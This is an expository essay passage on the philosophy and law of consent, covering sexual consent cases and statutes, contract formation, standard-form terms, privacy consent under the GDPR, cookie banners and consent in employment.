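Dougherty describes an inexperienced couple, Sid and Sara. Each is willing to have sex if the other is, but both are too shy to say so or to show it. Sid assumes that Sara will refuse if she doesn't want to, and they have sex. Sara consented according to the mental account, but not according to the other two.

Ferzan can support the mental account with American tort law, the law of private wrongs. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, describes a patient who agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to say so, and the surgeon removes them anyway while the patient is unconscious. According to the *Restatement*, the patient consented to the tonsillectomy. Ferzan admits that nobody has found a real case like this. Most people would want to keep well away from the surgeon, and a defender of the mental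 account can agree with them, because the surgeon took an outrageous risk with someone else's body, even though it happened to turn out well.

Dougherty holds that Sid acts wrongly, but far less seriously than Tony, who has sex with a woman he knows to be unwilling. He accepts that the most serious sexual offences are those committed against people who are unwilling. This creates a problem for campus campaigns that teach both that consent means affirmative consent and that sex without consent is rape, because together the two slogans imply that Sid is a rapist. Dougherty thinks both slogans can be true only if "consent" means something different in each.

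Another possibility is that Sara's willingness must affect what Sid does. *Consent & Causation*, a 2026 law review article, makes a preliminary case for requiring that consent be a proximate (roughly, direct) cause of the sex. Her willingness had at least some influence on what happened if Sid would have stopped at the first sign of reluctance, but it was merely lucky for him if he would have gone ahead whatever she thought.

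### The polite yes

Suppose a man asks his date to go to bed with him. She would rather not, but says yes because refusing seems rude. To apply the three accounts, we need to know what she has decided. If she has decided to go through with it to be nice, she consents on all three, because a person can consent to something she doesn't want. This is common. In a 1998 study by Lucia O'Sullivan and Elizabeth Allgeier, 160 American students in steady relationships kept diaries for two weeks, and more than a third recorded consenting to sexual activity they didn't want. They did it to please a partner, to feel closer or to avoid tension.

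Alternatively, she may say yes only because she expects him to remember an early meeting and decline, as a host might urge a tired guest to stay for another drink. She has never decided to let him touch her. The mental and hybrid accounts imply that she has not consented, but the communicative account implies that she has.

Bolinger defends the second answer, under certain conditions. Most people in the community must know that the words convey consent, and people who don't want to consent must be able to avoid saying them without undue burden. The permission ends if she takes the words back, or if the man has evidence that she doesn't mean them. If she stiffens when he kisses her, he can't rely on what she said in the restaurant. The more serious the act, the easier it must be to avoid giving the signal by accident.

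Ferzan objects that what a person says can be a poor guide to whether someone has wronged her. In *People v. Burnham*, a Californian case, a husband forced his wife to work as a prostitute. She told clients that she consented, but she did not. The case doesn't help us choose between the accounts, because her words don't count as consent on Bolinger's conditions either. The consequences of refusing would have been far too severe. Ferzan also thinks the communicative account would allow a society to make "I do" mean consent to sex with one's husband. Lawyers once defended the rule that a husband could not rape his wife by saying that she had consented at the altar. The same reply works here, because a woman could only have avoided saying "I do" by never marrying, which is too much to ask of her.

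A yes said out of politeness is harder to judge, because saying no would have caused the woman only some embarrassment. If she could easily have refused and gave no other sign of reluctance, it seems unfair to say that the man violated her rights. But she also had sex that she never chose to allow, and it would be callous to tell her that nothing went wrong.

### Wrong without blame

Ferzan deals with such cases by separating wrongdoing from blame, as Hurd does when she excuses the doctor who vaccinated an immigrant who had not consented. A person can also be to blame without doing wrong. If a man shoots an enemy he thinks is asleep, but the enemy is already dead, he is to blame even though he has killed nobody, and a court can convict him of attempted murder. On the mental account, a person who has sex can likewise do wrong without being to blame, or be to blame without doing wrong.

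| | He believes she is willing | He believes she is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **She is willing** | No wrong and no blame | No wrong, but he is to blame, and a court could convict him of an attempt |
| **She is unwilling** | Wrong, and blame depends on how he came to believe it | Wrong, and he is to blame |

The man who takes a polite yes at face value and the man who has convinced himself that a woman pushing him away is flirting both belong in the bottom left. Criminal lawyers distinguish them by how careless the mistake was. A person is *reckless* if he carries on despite knowing there is a substantial risk that his partner is unwilling. He is *negligent* if he doesn't notice the risk but should have. If a law requires recklessness, a man who sincerely believes that "no" means "yes" goes free. Ferzan is reluctant to punish negligence, because she thinks blame requires a choice to take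 a risk. But she also cites research showing that men often see sexual interest where there is none, so a rule that excuses every sincere mistake would apply often.

In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty (2018) offers a principle that both sides can accept. Someone who needs another person's consent to do something has a duty either not to do it or to investigate adequately whether that person is willing. How much investigation is adequate depends on what is at stake and how hard it is to find out. An email from a friend is enough for borrowing her car. With sex, the stakes are high, the partner is in the same room and asking is easy, so a person normally needs a clear indication from their partner.

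This is probably the best explanation of what Sid does wrong. He treats Sara as though her willingness didn't much matter, which is disrespectful even if she was willing. The explanation also weakens the argument that consent must be public so that people can know about it, since a man who does his duty will generally know anyway.

### Force, "no means no" and "yes means yes"

Older rape laws required force, and some required the victim to have resisted "to the utmost". In *Commonwealth v. Berkowitz* (1994), a woman had repeatedly said no to a man who neither threatened her nor used force beyond the sex itself. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that he had not raped her, and pointed out that she could easily have unlocked the door. It upheld only a conviction for indecent assault. In 2015, about half of American state rape statutes still required force, according to Tuerkheimer's *Rape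 on and Off Campus*.

Reformers have proposed two replacements. Under "no means no", a refusal settles the matter and the man can't argue that he took it for a yes. Under *affirmative consent*, or "yes means yes", sex is an offence unless the other person has indicated agreement. A third possibility is to define consent as willingness, with words and conduct as evidence. Leaving aside what the man believed, the models give these results:

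| Is it the offence? | Force required | "No means no" | Affirmative consent | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She says no and means it, and he uses no force | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She is unwilling but freezes | No | The rule alone doesn't settle it | Yes | Yes |
| She is willing but gives no sign of it | No | No | Yes | No |

Ferzan compares "no means no" to a red light, which drivers must obey even when no traffic is coming. She worries that such a rule can punish a man who reasonably believed, perhaps correctly, that his partner was willing. This is a weak objection to "no means no", since a man who hears a refusal can stop and ask. A more practical difficulty is that people often refuse without saying "no". Clausen (2020), in *"Next Time" Means "No"*, draws on linguistics research to argue that we need to recognise such refusals. When a colleague answers a lunch invitation with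 "maybe next week", we easily understand that as a refusal.

Affirmative consent is more controversial. Antioch College in Ohio adopted the first American campus policy in 1991 and, as Overthink's *Sexual Consent* recounts, required verbal consent to each new sexual activity. Most later policies are less strict. Yale's, for example, requires a clear yes, "verbal or otherwise". By 2018 more than 1,400 American universities had affirmative consent rules, but only a few states had put them into their criminal law. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, considered making sex without communicated agreement a minor offence punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2016 its council rejected this proposal and chose the willingness definition.

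Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016) presents the dispute as a result of the philosophical one. If consent requires communication, these rules demand only what morality already does, but if consent is mental, they demand more. Dougherty's duty to investigate complicates this, because a man who goes ahead without finding out does wrong on either view. But that wrong justifies only a proportionate penalty, and expelling Sid or sending him to prison would be hard to defend.

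Canadian law combines elements of the mental and communicative accounts. In *R v Ewanchuk* (1999), a man interviewed a seventeen-year-old in his van for a job, then invited her into the trailer behind it and touched her sexually. Each time she said no, he stopped for a while, then went further. The trial judge believed that she was unwilling but acquitted him because she had hidden her fear, which the judge treated as implied consent. The Supreme Court of Canada convicted him and held that implied consent is not a defence to sexual assault. Canadian courts decide whether an assault took place by looking at the complainant's own state of mind, which is close to the mental account. To decide whether the accused has an excuse, they ask whether he honestly believed that she had *communicated* a yes, by words or conduct, which is close to the communicative account. He must also have taken reasonable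 steps to find out whether she consented.

Since Sweden changed its law in 2018, prosecutors no longer have to show force or threats, only that the other person was not taking part voluntarily. Courts must pay particular attention to whether that person expressed willingness in words, deeds or some other way. The same reform created the crime of negligent rape, with a maximum of four years in prison, for people who are grossly careless about whether the other person is willing. This covers the bottom left of the first table by making a careless man guilty of a lesser crime than a man who knew the other person was unwilling.

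Until November 2025, France defined rape by violence, constraint, threat or surprise. It then made lack of consent the basis of the offence. Consent must be free and informed, specific, given beforehand and revocable, and courts can't infer it from silence or a lack of reaction alone. The code still lists the four older circumstances as situations in which there is no consent.

### How people signal consent

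Most people ask for and give consent without words. When Susan Hickman and Charlene Muehlenhard surveyed American students in 1999, the signal both sexes reported most often was not resisting. In a later survey reported by the *New York Times*, 61% of men said they judged consent from a partner's body language, but only 10% of women said they gave it that way. The women were more likely to wait for a man to ask. If these answers are accurate, many men are reading signals that women don't think they are sending.

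Jossy Forrest and Jessie Ford found in 2026 that many young heterosexual men don't ask for consent aloud because they consider it awkward or disruptive and fear it will put a partner off. Some also thought a woman might say yes without wanting sex. Instead they judge consent from a combination of clues such as touch, trust, place and timing, which the researchers call "multi-factor authentication". The term makes these clues sound a little more reliable than they are. A bank's security checks are useful because an impostor would fail some of them, but a woman can trust a man, go to his flat at midnight and still not want to have sex with him.

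The most notorious figures concern insincere refusals. In 1988 Muehlenhard and Lisa Hollabaugh asked 610 female students whether they had ever said no to sex while intending to say yes, and 39% said they had. Bolinger describes how the philosopher Douglas Husak and the law professor George Thomas used this survey to argue that a man might reasonably take a no for a yes. But a woman who has done this once may have meant all her other refusals. And when Muehlenhard and a colleague later asked students to describe such occasions, many turned out to have meant no when they said it.

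A law that required explicit words would therefore criminalize many people whose partners were happy. It would also be unfair to people who can't speak. But the same studies don't show that unspoken signals work well. Bolinger's rule is more sensible than either extreme. It forbids relying on a weak signal when a stronger one is easy to get, if a mistake would be serious and would mainly affect the other person. Flirting is weak evidence that someone wants sex, and asking them gives stronger evidence. A couple who have been together for ten years can usually rely on weaker signals, though even they need words when one of them wants to try something new.

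### Stopping, safewords and sleep

Consent to sex covers particular acts. A woman who agrees to one kind of sex has not agreed to another, or to being filmed, or to having synthetic sexual images made of her. She can withdraw consent at any moment. On the mental account she does so by changing her mind, but her partner is to blame only if he continues when he notices, or should notice, that she has. On the other two accounts she has to show that she has changed her mind, though going limp or pulling away may be enough.

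Some people enjoy sex in which one partner pretends to resist. They can't use "stop" to mean stop, so they agree beforehand on a *safeword*, a word nobody would say by accident during sex, and saying it withdraws consent. Bolinger treats this as a small private convention that lets two people change what "no" means between themselves, but not for anyone else, provided they clearly agree to it first.

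An unconscious person cannot use a safeword. In *R v J.A.* (2011), a Canadian woman let her partner choke her until she passed out, and he penetrated her with a sex toy while she was unconscious. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by six votes to three, that she could not have consented to this in advance, because the criminal code requires a person to be conscious throughout so that she can withdraw her consent at any point. The dissenting judges objected that this denied her a choice she might freely make, and that it would make a man a criminal for kissing his sleeping wife.

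None of the three accounts explains the majority's decision, since a woman in this position may have both chosen the act and said so. Her inability to withdraw consent doesn't fully explain it either, because a patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent, yet surgeons may still operate on her. But surgery often requires anaesthetic, other staff are watching, and there are records of what she agreed to. A sleeping partner usually has none of these protections, and she may never find out if something happens that she didn't agree to. This is a good reason for a strict legal rule, but it doesn't show that a couple who have carefully agreed on something have wronged each other.

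### Age and drink

Most countries set an age of consent between 14 and 18. Ferzan describes such a rule as a proxy that saves courts from testing each teenager's capacity directly. Judgement develops gradually, so a fixed age is wrong for some individuals, but letting adults decide whether a particular fifteen-year-old was mature enough would be much worse. The American law professor Jennifer Drobac has suggested an intermediate stage, in which people aged 16 to 21 could "assent" to sex with someone significantly older and cancel that assent afterwards, which would allow them to sue.

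In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa (2024) argue that students, employees and some teenagers can fully consent to a predatory relationship with someone older and still be wronged by it. If we insist that they couldn't consent, a woman who remembers making a decision has to give up either her belief that the man wronged her or her belief that she was capable of deciding.

Drunkenness causes more difficulty in practice. An unconscious person can't consent, and a person who has had one glass of wine can. In between, Canadian courts consider how drunk the person was, and lawyers there say that drunken consent is still consent. Requiring affirmative consent doesn't help, because often the person said yes very clearly but could barely stand. Ferzan says that colleges must solve this problem whatever definition of consent they adopt. The tests of capacity used in medicine suggest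 checking whether the person understands who she is with and what is about to happen, and whether she can hold on to a decision. A doctor who is unsure can postpone the operation and assess the patient again. A man who is unsure can also wait until the morning, and he has much less reason than the doctor to go ahead.

### Is consent too low a standard?

Some feminists think this effort to define consent is misplaced. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1989 that where men have more power than women, women learn to go along with what men want, and the law treats this as consent regardless of whether they were in a position to refuse. This is plainly true of some relationships. A woman may say yes because she expects her partner to rape her if she says no, and a rule that requires only a yes would count this as consent. But if inequality always invalidated consent, a woman could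 not consent to sex with any man, and we could no longer use consent to distinguish the sex she welcomed from the sex she didn't.

Also in 1989, Lois Pineau objected to the way courts treated date rape. They asked whether a man could reasonably have believed that the woman consented, and assumed that women commonly enjoy being worn down by someone who ignores their protests. Pineau thought this assumption was absurd. She compared good sex to a good conversation, in which each person keeps checking that the other is still interested. If a man didn't communicate with his partner like this, he had no reasonable grounds for believing that she consented. Pineau proposed this as a legal test, but *The Communicative Criterion* adopts it as a standard for how people should behave. It works better that way, because a couple can have dull, inattentive sex to which both of them agreed, and that shouldn't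 be prosecuted.

The philosopher Quill Kukla accepts much of MacKinnon's description but not the conclusion. In a 2021 essay, they argue that nobody is fully autonomous. People are tired, drunk, disabled, in love or short of money, and many depend on the person they sleep with. If real consent required full autonomy, almost no sex would be consensual. Kukla thinks that people with limited autonomy can still consent if they have enough support. Kukla calls this support scaffolding, and it includes being able to leave, trusting the other person, being safe, having friends or institutions to turn to, and being believed by others.

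Suppose a woman with early dementia lives in a care home and wants to have sex with her husband. Under a strict test of capacity, she might be forbidden to for the rest of her life. Under Kukla's approach, the decision would depend on whether she can show that she wants to stop, whether he pays attention when she does, and whether someone she trusts would notice if she became distressed afterwards. Staff can check these things and often improve them. The approach also explains why the same yes can be good enough in one place and not in another. A woman at home, with her own money and a phone, can change her mind far more easily than a woman alone with a man on his boat.

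Kukla doesn't say how much scaffolding is enough, which a criminal court would need to know. Kukla also agrees with the critics that consent is only part of good sex. In *Sex Beyond "Yes"*, they complain that talk of consent encourages us to imagine one person making a request and the other granting or refusing it. Couples also suggest things, invite each other and work out together what they would like. Someone who has only learned to ask for permission hasn't learned to do these things.

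## What does agreement settle in business?

Business agreements are harder to get out of than consent to sex or surgery, because they contain promises as well as permissions. A woman who agrees in March to buy a house in June usually has to go through with it, even if she no longer wants the house.

Business promises would be worth little if either side could escape them by claiming to have meant something else. Courts therefore give more weight to what the parties said than to what they were thinking.

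### Words and intentions

Suppose a man emails his neighbour, "You can have my red bicycle for £100," and she accepts. He was thinking of the rusty one in his shed, but she reasonably took him to mean the one he rides every day. Under the *objective theory* of contract, courts ask how a reasonable person in her place would have understood him, so the contract is for the bicycle he rides. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that even if twenty bishops proved that a man had meant something unusual by his words, the court would hold him to the usual meaning. According to Solan's *Contract as Agreement*, lawyers still quote this remark, and few dispute that American courts work this way.

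Barnett (2011), in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent*, gives two practical reasons for the objective theory. First, the neighbour can't know what the man privately intended, and she may already have sold her old bicycle, relying on what he wrote. Second, a rule that favoured private intentions would reward cheats. A buyer could keep evidence of a secret reservation, hold the seller to the deal if prices rose, and produce the evidence to get out of it if they fell.

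The objective theory is awkward for anyone who thinks contracts bind people because they chose to be bound. The legal philosopher Charles Fried defended a view like this in 1981. He argued that a contract is a promise, and that people must keep promises because they deliberately used a convention that gives others grounds to trust them. But the man with two bicycles never deliberately promised the good one. Fried accepted this and concluded that courts impose a standard from outside the agreement in such cases.

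Barnett thinks the objective theory is too central to contract law to treat as an outside standard. In *A Consent Theory of Contract* (1986), he had already argued that the five best-known accounts of why courts should enforce agreements, which appeal to will, reliance, fairness, efficiency and bargain, all have basic flaws. On his own theory, a court should presume that a commitment is enforceable if the person manifested an intention to be legally bound by it. When a father promises his daughter a trip to the zoo, neither of them imagines that she could sue if he broke the promise. A builder who signs an agreement to repair a roof also makes a promise, but he accepts legal responsibility if he doesn't keep it. Barnett calls this acceptance of legal responsibility consent.

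Because consent must be manifested, the man with the bicycles consented when his email conveyed that he was making a deal, whatever he privately had in mind. This resembles the communicative account of sexual consent, and Barnett adds a similar safeguard. If the neighbour knew that the man meant the rusty bicycle, she can't hold him to the ordinary meaning of his words. If they both used a word in the same private sense, that sense counts. Fraud, threats and incompetence can defeat the presumption that the agreement is enforceable.

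The theory is less convincing about matters that the parties never discussed. If a shop sells a kettle that doesn't boil, the law decides who bears the loss unless the parties have agreed on something else. Lawyers call this a *default rule*. Barnett argues that people who could have changed the rule and kept quiet have consented to it. He admits that most customers don't know the rule and that it isn't worth paying a lawyer more than the price of the kettle to find out. So he wants the default to be whatever ordinary customers would expect. A shop that prefers a different rule would have to put it in writing, which would warn customers that something unusual applies, provided they read it.

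### Agreeing to the small print

Most consumer contracts are standard-form contracts, with terms that one side drafts and offers to everyone without negotiation. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave an influential account of them in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He thought it was pointless to ask whether a customer agrees to each clause. In his view, she agrees to the few terms she discussed, such as the price, and to the general type of deal. She also gives *blanket assent* to the other terms on the form, as long as they are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the terms she discussed.

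For example, a woman who rents a small car for three days has agreed to the car, the dates and the price. Her blanket assent covers a clause that requires her to return the car with a full tank. It doesn't cover a clause that lets the firm give her a bicycle instead, since that would defeat the purpose of the deal, or one that lets the firm keep her luggage.

Barnett (2002), in *Consenting to Form Contracts*, similarly regards form contracts as legitimate, though he allows judges to examine some of their terms more strictly than negotiated ones. He compares signing a form to telling a close friend that you will do whatever she writes on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope. You have certainly agreed to something, even though you don't know what it is.

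He also defends two American decisions that many scholars dislike. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State had slipped on deck, and the Supreme Court enforced a clause on her ticket that required her to sue in Florida. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a couple ordered a computer by phone and found a list of terms in the box, including one requiring disputes to go to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. The terms applied unless they returned the computer within thirty days. They kept it, and the court held them to the terms.

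Margaret Jane Radin rejects all this in her 2013 book *Boilerplate*. She thinks that people can't agree to a term if they don't know it exists, and that calling their ignorance "consent" degrades the word. She also objects on political grounds that legislatures give people rights, such as the right to sue in court, and firms then use their forms to delete those rights for millions of customers at once.

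The sealed envelope example doesn't answer Radin's objection. You would agree to accept unseen terms only from someone who cares about you, while the firm's lawyers work for the firm, and its competitors may offer much the same terms. Llewellyn's version is better because it limits what the envelope can contain. But under his rule a judge decides which unread terms are reasonable, so the customer's protection depends much more on the judge's standards than on her own consent.

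Radin's objection is still too strong for ordinary clauses. The woman renting the car knows that the form contains more than the price, and she would rather have the car than spend an hour on the details. That seems a good enough reason to hold her to the clause about the full tank. A clause that takes away her right to sue is different, because it has little to do with what she came for and she has no reason to expect it.

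### How many people read the terms?

Economists can reply to Radin with the *informed minority* hypothesis, which holds that a few careful shoppers are enough to protect everyone, even if most customers read nothing. A firm with harsh terms would lose the careful shoppers' business to its competitors.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A firm that drove all of these readers away would lose very little business. The licences were a click away, so the difficulty seems to be reading and understanding them, not finding them. Because the study followed ordinary browsing, its result is hard to dismiss as a laboratory effect. But how people treat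 a licence for cheap software is a poor guide to how carefully they read a mortgage.

Lawmakers often respond by requiring firms to display their terms more prominently. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used similar browsing records to check whether this helps. More prominent display made almost no difference to how many shoppers read the licence, and those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

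For *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 students to join it. The students could read the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74% skipped it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take an average reader at least fifteen minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% accepted. People who declined spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than people who agreed.

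One of two traps in the terms let NameDrop pass users' data to their employers and to the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. The other required users to ["immediately assign their first-born child"]() to the company.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of the students missed these clauses. Sovern points out in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that they were undergraduates in a communications class, who might have been unusually careless. But the researchers later tried a similar trick on 500 people aged 50 or over. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that most of them accepted terms requiring them to hand over a kidney or another spare organ.

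No court would enforce the clause about the child, and Llewellyn's rule easily excludes it. The clause about employers is more worrying, because a real company could act on it. If a student complained that her boss had seen her messages, the company would reply that she had agreed to it.

### Disney and the limits of a click

In October 2023 Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor with severe allergies to nuts and dairy, ate at an Irish pub in Disney Springs, a shopping and dining complex that Disney owns in Florida. According to the lawsuit, the waiter repeatedly assured her that the food was safe. She collapsed about 45 minutes later and died. Her widower, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the pub and Disney.

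Michigan Public's *Disney backtracks on request to toss wrongful death suit over Disney+ agreement* (2024) reports that Disney's lawyers asked the court to send the case to arbitration because Piccolo had signed up for a month's trial of Disney+ in 2019. The terms required arbitration of "any dispute" with the company. He had accepted similar terms when he bought park tickets online in September 2023, and the lawyers said it was "immaterial" whether he had read any of them. Piccolo's lawyers replied that no reading of a streaming agreement could cover a death in a restaurant. They added that he was suing on behalf of his wife's estate, which had not agreed to any terms and did not exist when he accepted them.

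If only the words matter, Disney had a plausible argument, since a wrongful-death claim is a dispute. But a reasonable person signing up to watch films would take "any dispute" to mean one about the service, such as an unexpected charge. On Llewellyn's account, blanket assent covers details of the customer's deal, and restaurant safety is not a detail of a streaming subscription. The park tickets gave Disney a better argument, because they were at least for the same holiday. Neither click resolves the objection about the estate, because Piccolo could give up his own right to a jury, but it is much less clear that he could give up his wife's.

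No judge decided the point. Disney withdrew its request in August 2024 after a public outcry, six weeks before the hearing (Marcelo, 2024, *Disney recalibrates legal strategy for allergy-death lawsuit, promises ‘sensitive approach’*). Piccolo dropped the whole lawsuit in February 2026, and the filing in Inside the Magic's *Update Released in Death of Medical Doctor at Disney Springs* (2026) shows that he can't bring it again. Such a dismissal often follows a private settlement, but neither side has confirmed one.

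### Permission to use data

Agreeing to a privacy policy is closer to the consent a patient gives a doctor, because the user is permitting a company to collect and use information about her, not promising to do anything herself. In the United States, the traditional model is *notice and choice*, in which a firm discloses its practices and the user accepts or declines. In practice, the notice is a document like NameDrop's, and the choice is often between accepting it and not using the service.

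The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, sets a higher standard. Consent must be:

- *freely given*, so that a person can refuse without suffering for it
- *specific* to a stated purpose, so that agreeing to a newsletter doesn't permit the firm to sell her address
- *informed*, so that she knows at least who wants the data and why
- *unambiguous*, which requires a statement or some other clear action

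Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. Silence does not count as consent, and neither does a box the firm has already ticked. A click that would bind a customer to buy a sofa may therefore not give the shop permission to track her.

Under the GDPR, firms don't always need consent to use personal data. Foley & Lardner's *No More Default Setting* (2026) explains that consent is one of six legal grounds. Another is "legitimate interests", which covers uses such as fraud prevention if they are necessary and the person's rights don't outweigh them. Many firms have relied on this ground when consent was awkward to collect. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, warned firms not to treat it as a default.

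### Cookie banners

Europeans mostly encounter these rules through banners that ask them to accept cookies, small files that websites store on visitors' devices and often use to track them. Many banners make refusing more tedious than accepting.

In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent banner systems. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers drew from European law. They then tested how banner design affected consent by showing different designs to 40 people. Moving the "reject" button off the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

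A larger 2019 study by Christine Utz and colleagues, with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, also found that nudges had a large effect on people's choices. They estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose separately, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies. Leaving a box unticked is also the easiest thing to do, so this doesn't show that 99.9% of people object to tracking. But it suggests that responses to banners mostly reflect which option took the least effort, and so are poor evidence of what people are willing to allow.

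European regulators have started to object to such designs elsewhere too. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR*, the European Data Protection Board said in September 2026 that platforms offering several ways of recommending content should present them equally and not nudge users towards the ones that rely on profiling.

### European law in late 2026

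The European Commission proposed to let people state their choice about tracking once, for example in their browser, and to make websites respect it. National governments rejected this idea in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes how they would keep the current cookie rules but let websites do more without consent, such as measuring audience size or keeping a device secure.

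Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* adds that visitors could refuse with a single click, and a website could not then ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. None of this is law yet. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

The proposal would reduce banners in two ways. The exemptions drop the request for consent where the governments think little is at stake, much as review boards do with low-risk medical research. The four-month rule stops websites from wearing people down. But someone who objects to all tracking would still have to refuse it on each site, which the browser setting would have made unnecessary.

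"Consent or pay" is also unsettled. In November 2023 Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between paying a monthly fee and accepting personalised advertising. In April 2025 the Commission fined the company €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms, because users had no equivalent option that used less of their data. Meta then agreed to let users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026. According to reporter.gr's *Meta*, the Commission acknowledged this offer and said it would gather evidence on how it worked.

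BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, said in March 2026 that the new version still broke the law. Swissinfo's *Consumidores UE alertan nuevo modelo de Meta* (2026) reports BEUC's complaint that the wording and layout steer people towards full personalisation. The governments' October text neither bans such schemes in general nor approves all of them.

A fee doesn't automatically make consent unfree. A newspaper has to earn money, and a reader who dislikes both its price and its advertising can read another newspaper. Leaving a social network is harder for someone whose friends all use it, so a third option with less tracking matters more there.

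### Should users know more, or less?

Several writers think that better consent banners wouldn't solve the problem. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that most privacy consent is a fiction, and that attempts to make it real will fail because people have too many decisions to make and can't foresee how firms will combine their data. But he doesn't want to abolish it, since officials might then decide everything. He proposes that the law treat such consent as doubtful, so that it gives a firm only a weak and limited permission, which regulators could easily overturn. The firm would also have duties that users couldn't waive by clicking, including to be loyal to them, respect their reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

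Under Solove's proposal, NameDrop could use a student's messages to run the network but could not send them to her employer. This is similar to Llewellyn's approach, with a stricter limit on what the unread terms can contain. Firms would also be less certain of what they may do.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, gives consent a smaller role. On her theory of *contextual integrity*, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient knows without reading a policy that her doctor may discuss her symptoms with a specialist, and she would be appalled if he discussed them with her bank. Consent matters where the norms require it, as when a friend asks before repeating a secret.

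Nissenbaum also explains that clearer notices are hard to write because a short notice leaves out details that matter, and a notice that includes them is too long to read. Her own approach works best for old institutions with settled norms, such as medicine. It helps less with a new kind of app because people may not yet share expectations about it. Existing norms can also be bad. Nissenbaum would judge them by whether they serve the purposes of the setting, which is sensible but leaves room for disagreement.

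In *Online Consent*, Bartek Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert borrow the idea of a right not to know from medical ethics. They argue that if a patient who waives an explanation of the risks can still give valid consent, so can an internet user who chooses not to read a privacy policy before clicking to accept it.

Chomanski and Lauwaert are right that ignorance doesn't always invalidate consent. A person who doesn't find out how a weather app uses her location may prefer to spend her time on other things. But a patient who waives an explanation has a doctor who is obliged to act in her interests, and she knows roughly what she is declining to hear. A NameDrop user had no such protection and no reason to suspect that there was a clause about her employer. Chomanski and Lauwaert's argument would be much stronger if firms had the duties that Solove proposes, because it would then be safer not to know.

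### Employees

An employment contract also involves something like blanket assent. A new accountant agrees to follow reasonable instructions within her job, without agreeing to each task in advance. Her manager can therefore ask her to check an invoice but not to clean his house.

Consent is harder to assess once an employee has started work. Suppose her employer asks the staff to consent to software that records everything they type. She may worry that she will lose a promotion if she refuses, even if nobody has threatened her, and the employer can't easily prove that her worry is groundless. In its guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board therefore regards employees' consent as unlikely to be free in most cases. An employer who needs her bank details to pay her should rely on the employment contract rather than her consent, and one who has no legal ground for the software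 except consent should not install it.

Employees can still sometimes consent. The Board gives the example of a film crew working in part of an office. The employer may ask the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background, if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and suffers no penalty. The staff still depend on their employer, but they lose nothing by refusing. Poverty makes it harder to refuse the job itself, which is why philosophers argue about whether sweatshop workers' consent is enough.

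### Consent by a whole community

Many rules of business don't come from a contract that anyone signed or clicked on. At an auction, a nod can count as a bid, and a dealer who nods can't later object that he signed nothing. The American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee tried to explain why such rules bind people with their *integrative social contracts theory*, which they presented in a 1994 article and in their book *Ties That Bind* (1999).

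The theory uses two kinds of contract, the first of which is hypothetical. Donaldson and Dunfee ask what basic rules for economic life rational people would agree to if they didn't know which community they belonged to. They think these people would leave each community, such as a firm, a trade or a country, a good deal of "moral free space" to make its own rules, because no general theory could settle in advance how to run both a fish market and a bank.

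The second kind consists of the actual, mostly unwritten agreements within those communities. A rule is authentic only if most members follow it and approve of it, and they must be free to object and to leave. The rule must also be compatible with *hypernorms*, principles so basic that they apply to every community, such as respect for fundamental human rights. If all the builders in a town happily agree not to hire women, their agreement doesn't make the practice acceptable.

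Suppose a sales manager travels to a country where business partners exchange expensive presents, which her company forbids. If the presents are really bribes that cheat the other firm's shareholders, a hypernorm probably rules them out. If they are a harmless courtesy, she has to decide which community's rule applies. Donaldson and Dunfee offer rules of thumb for deciding, such as that a community may follow its own custom if it doesn't seriously harm outsiders.

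The theory explains local customs better than it shows that people have consented to them. A young trader who joins a bank and finds that everyone works until midnight may go along with it because she needs the salary. Donaldson and Dunfee require that she be able to leave, but David Hume made fun of this kind of argument in 1748. He said we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, though he would have to jump into the sea to leave. The trader's position is less desperate than the man's, but if every other bank keeps the same hours, her right to leave is weak evidence that she agrees with the custom.

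## When do deception, pressure or a lack of alternatives undo consent?

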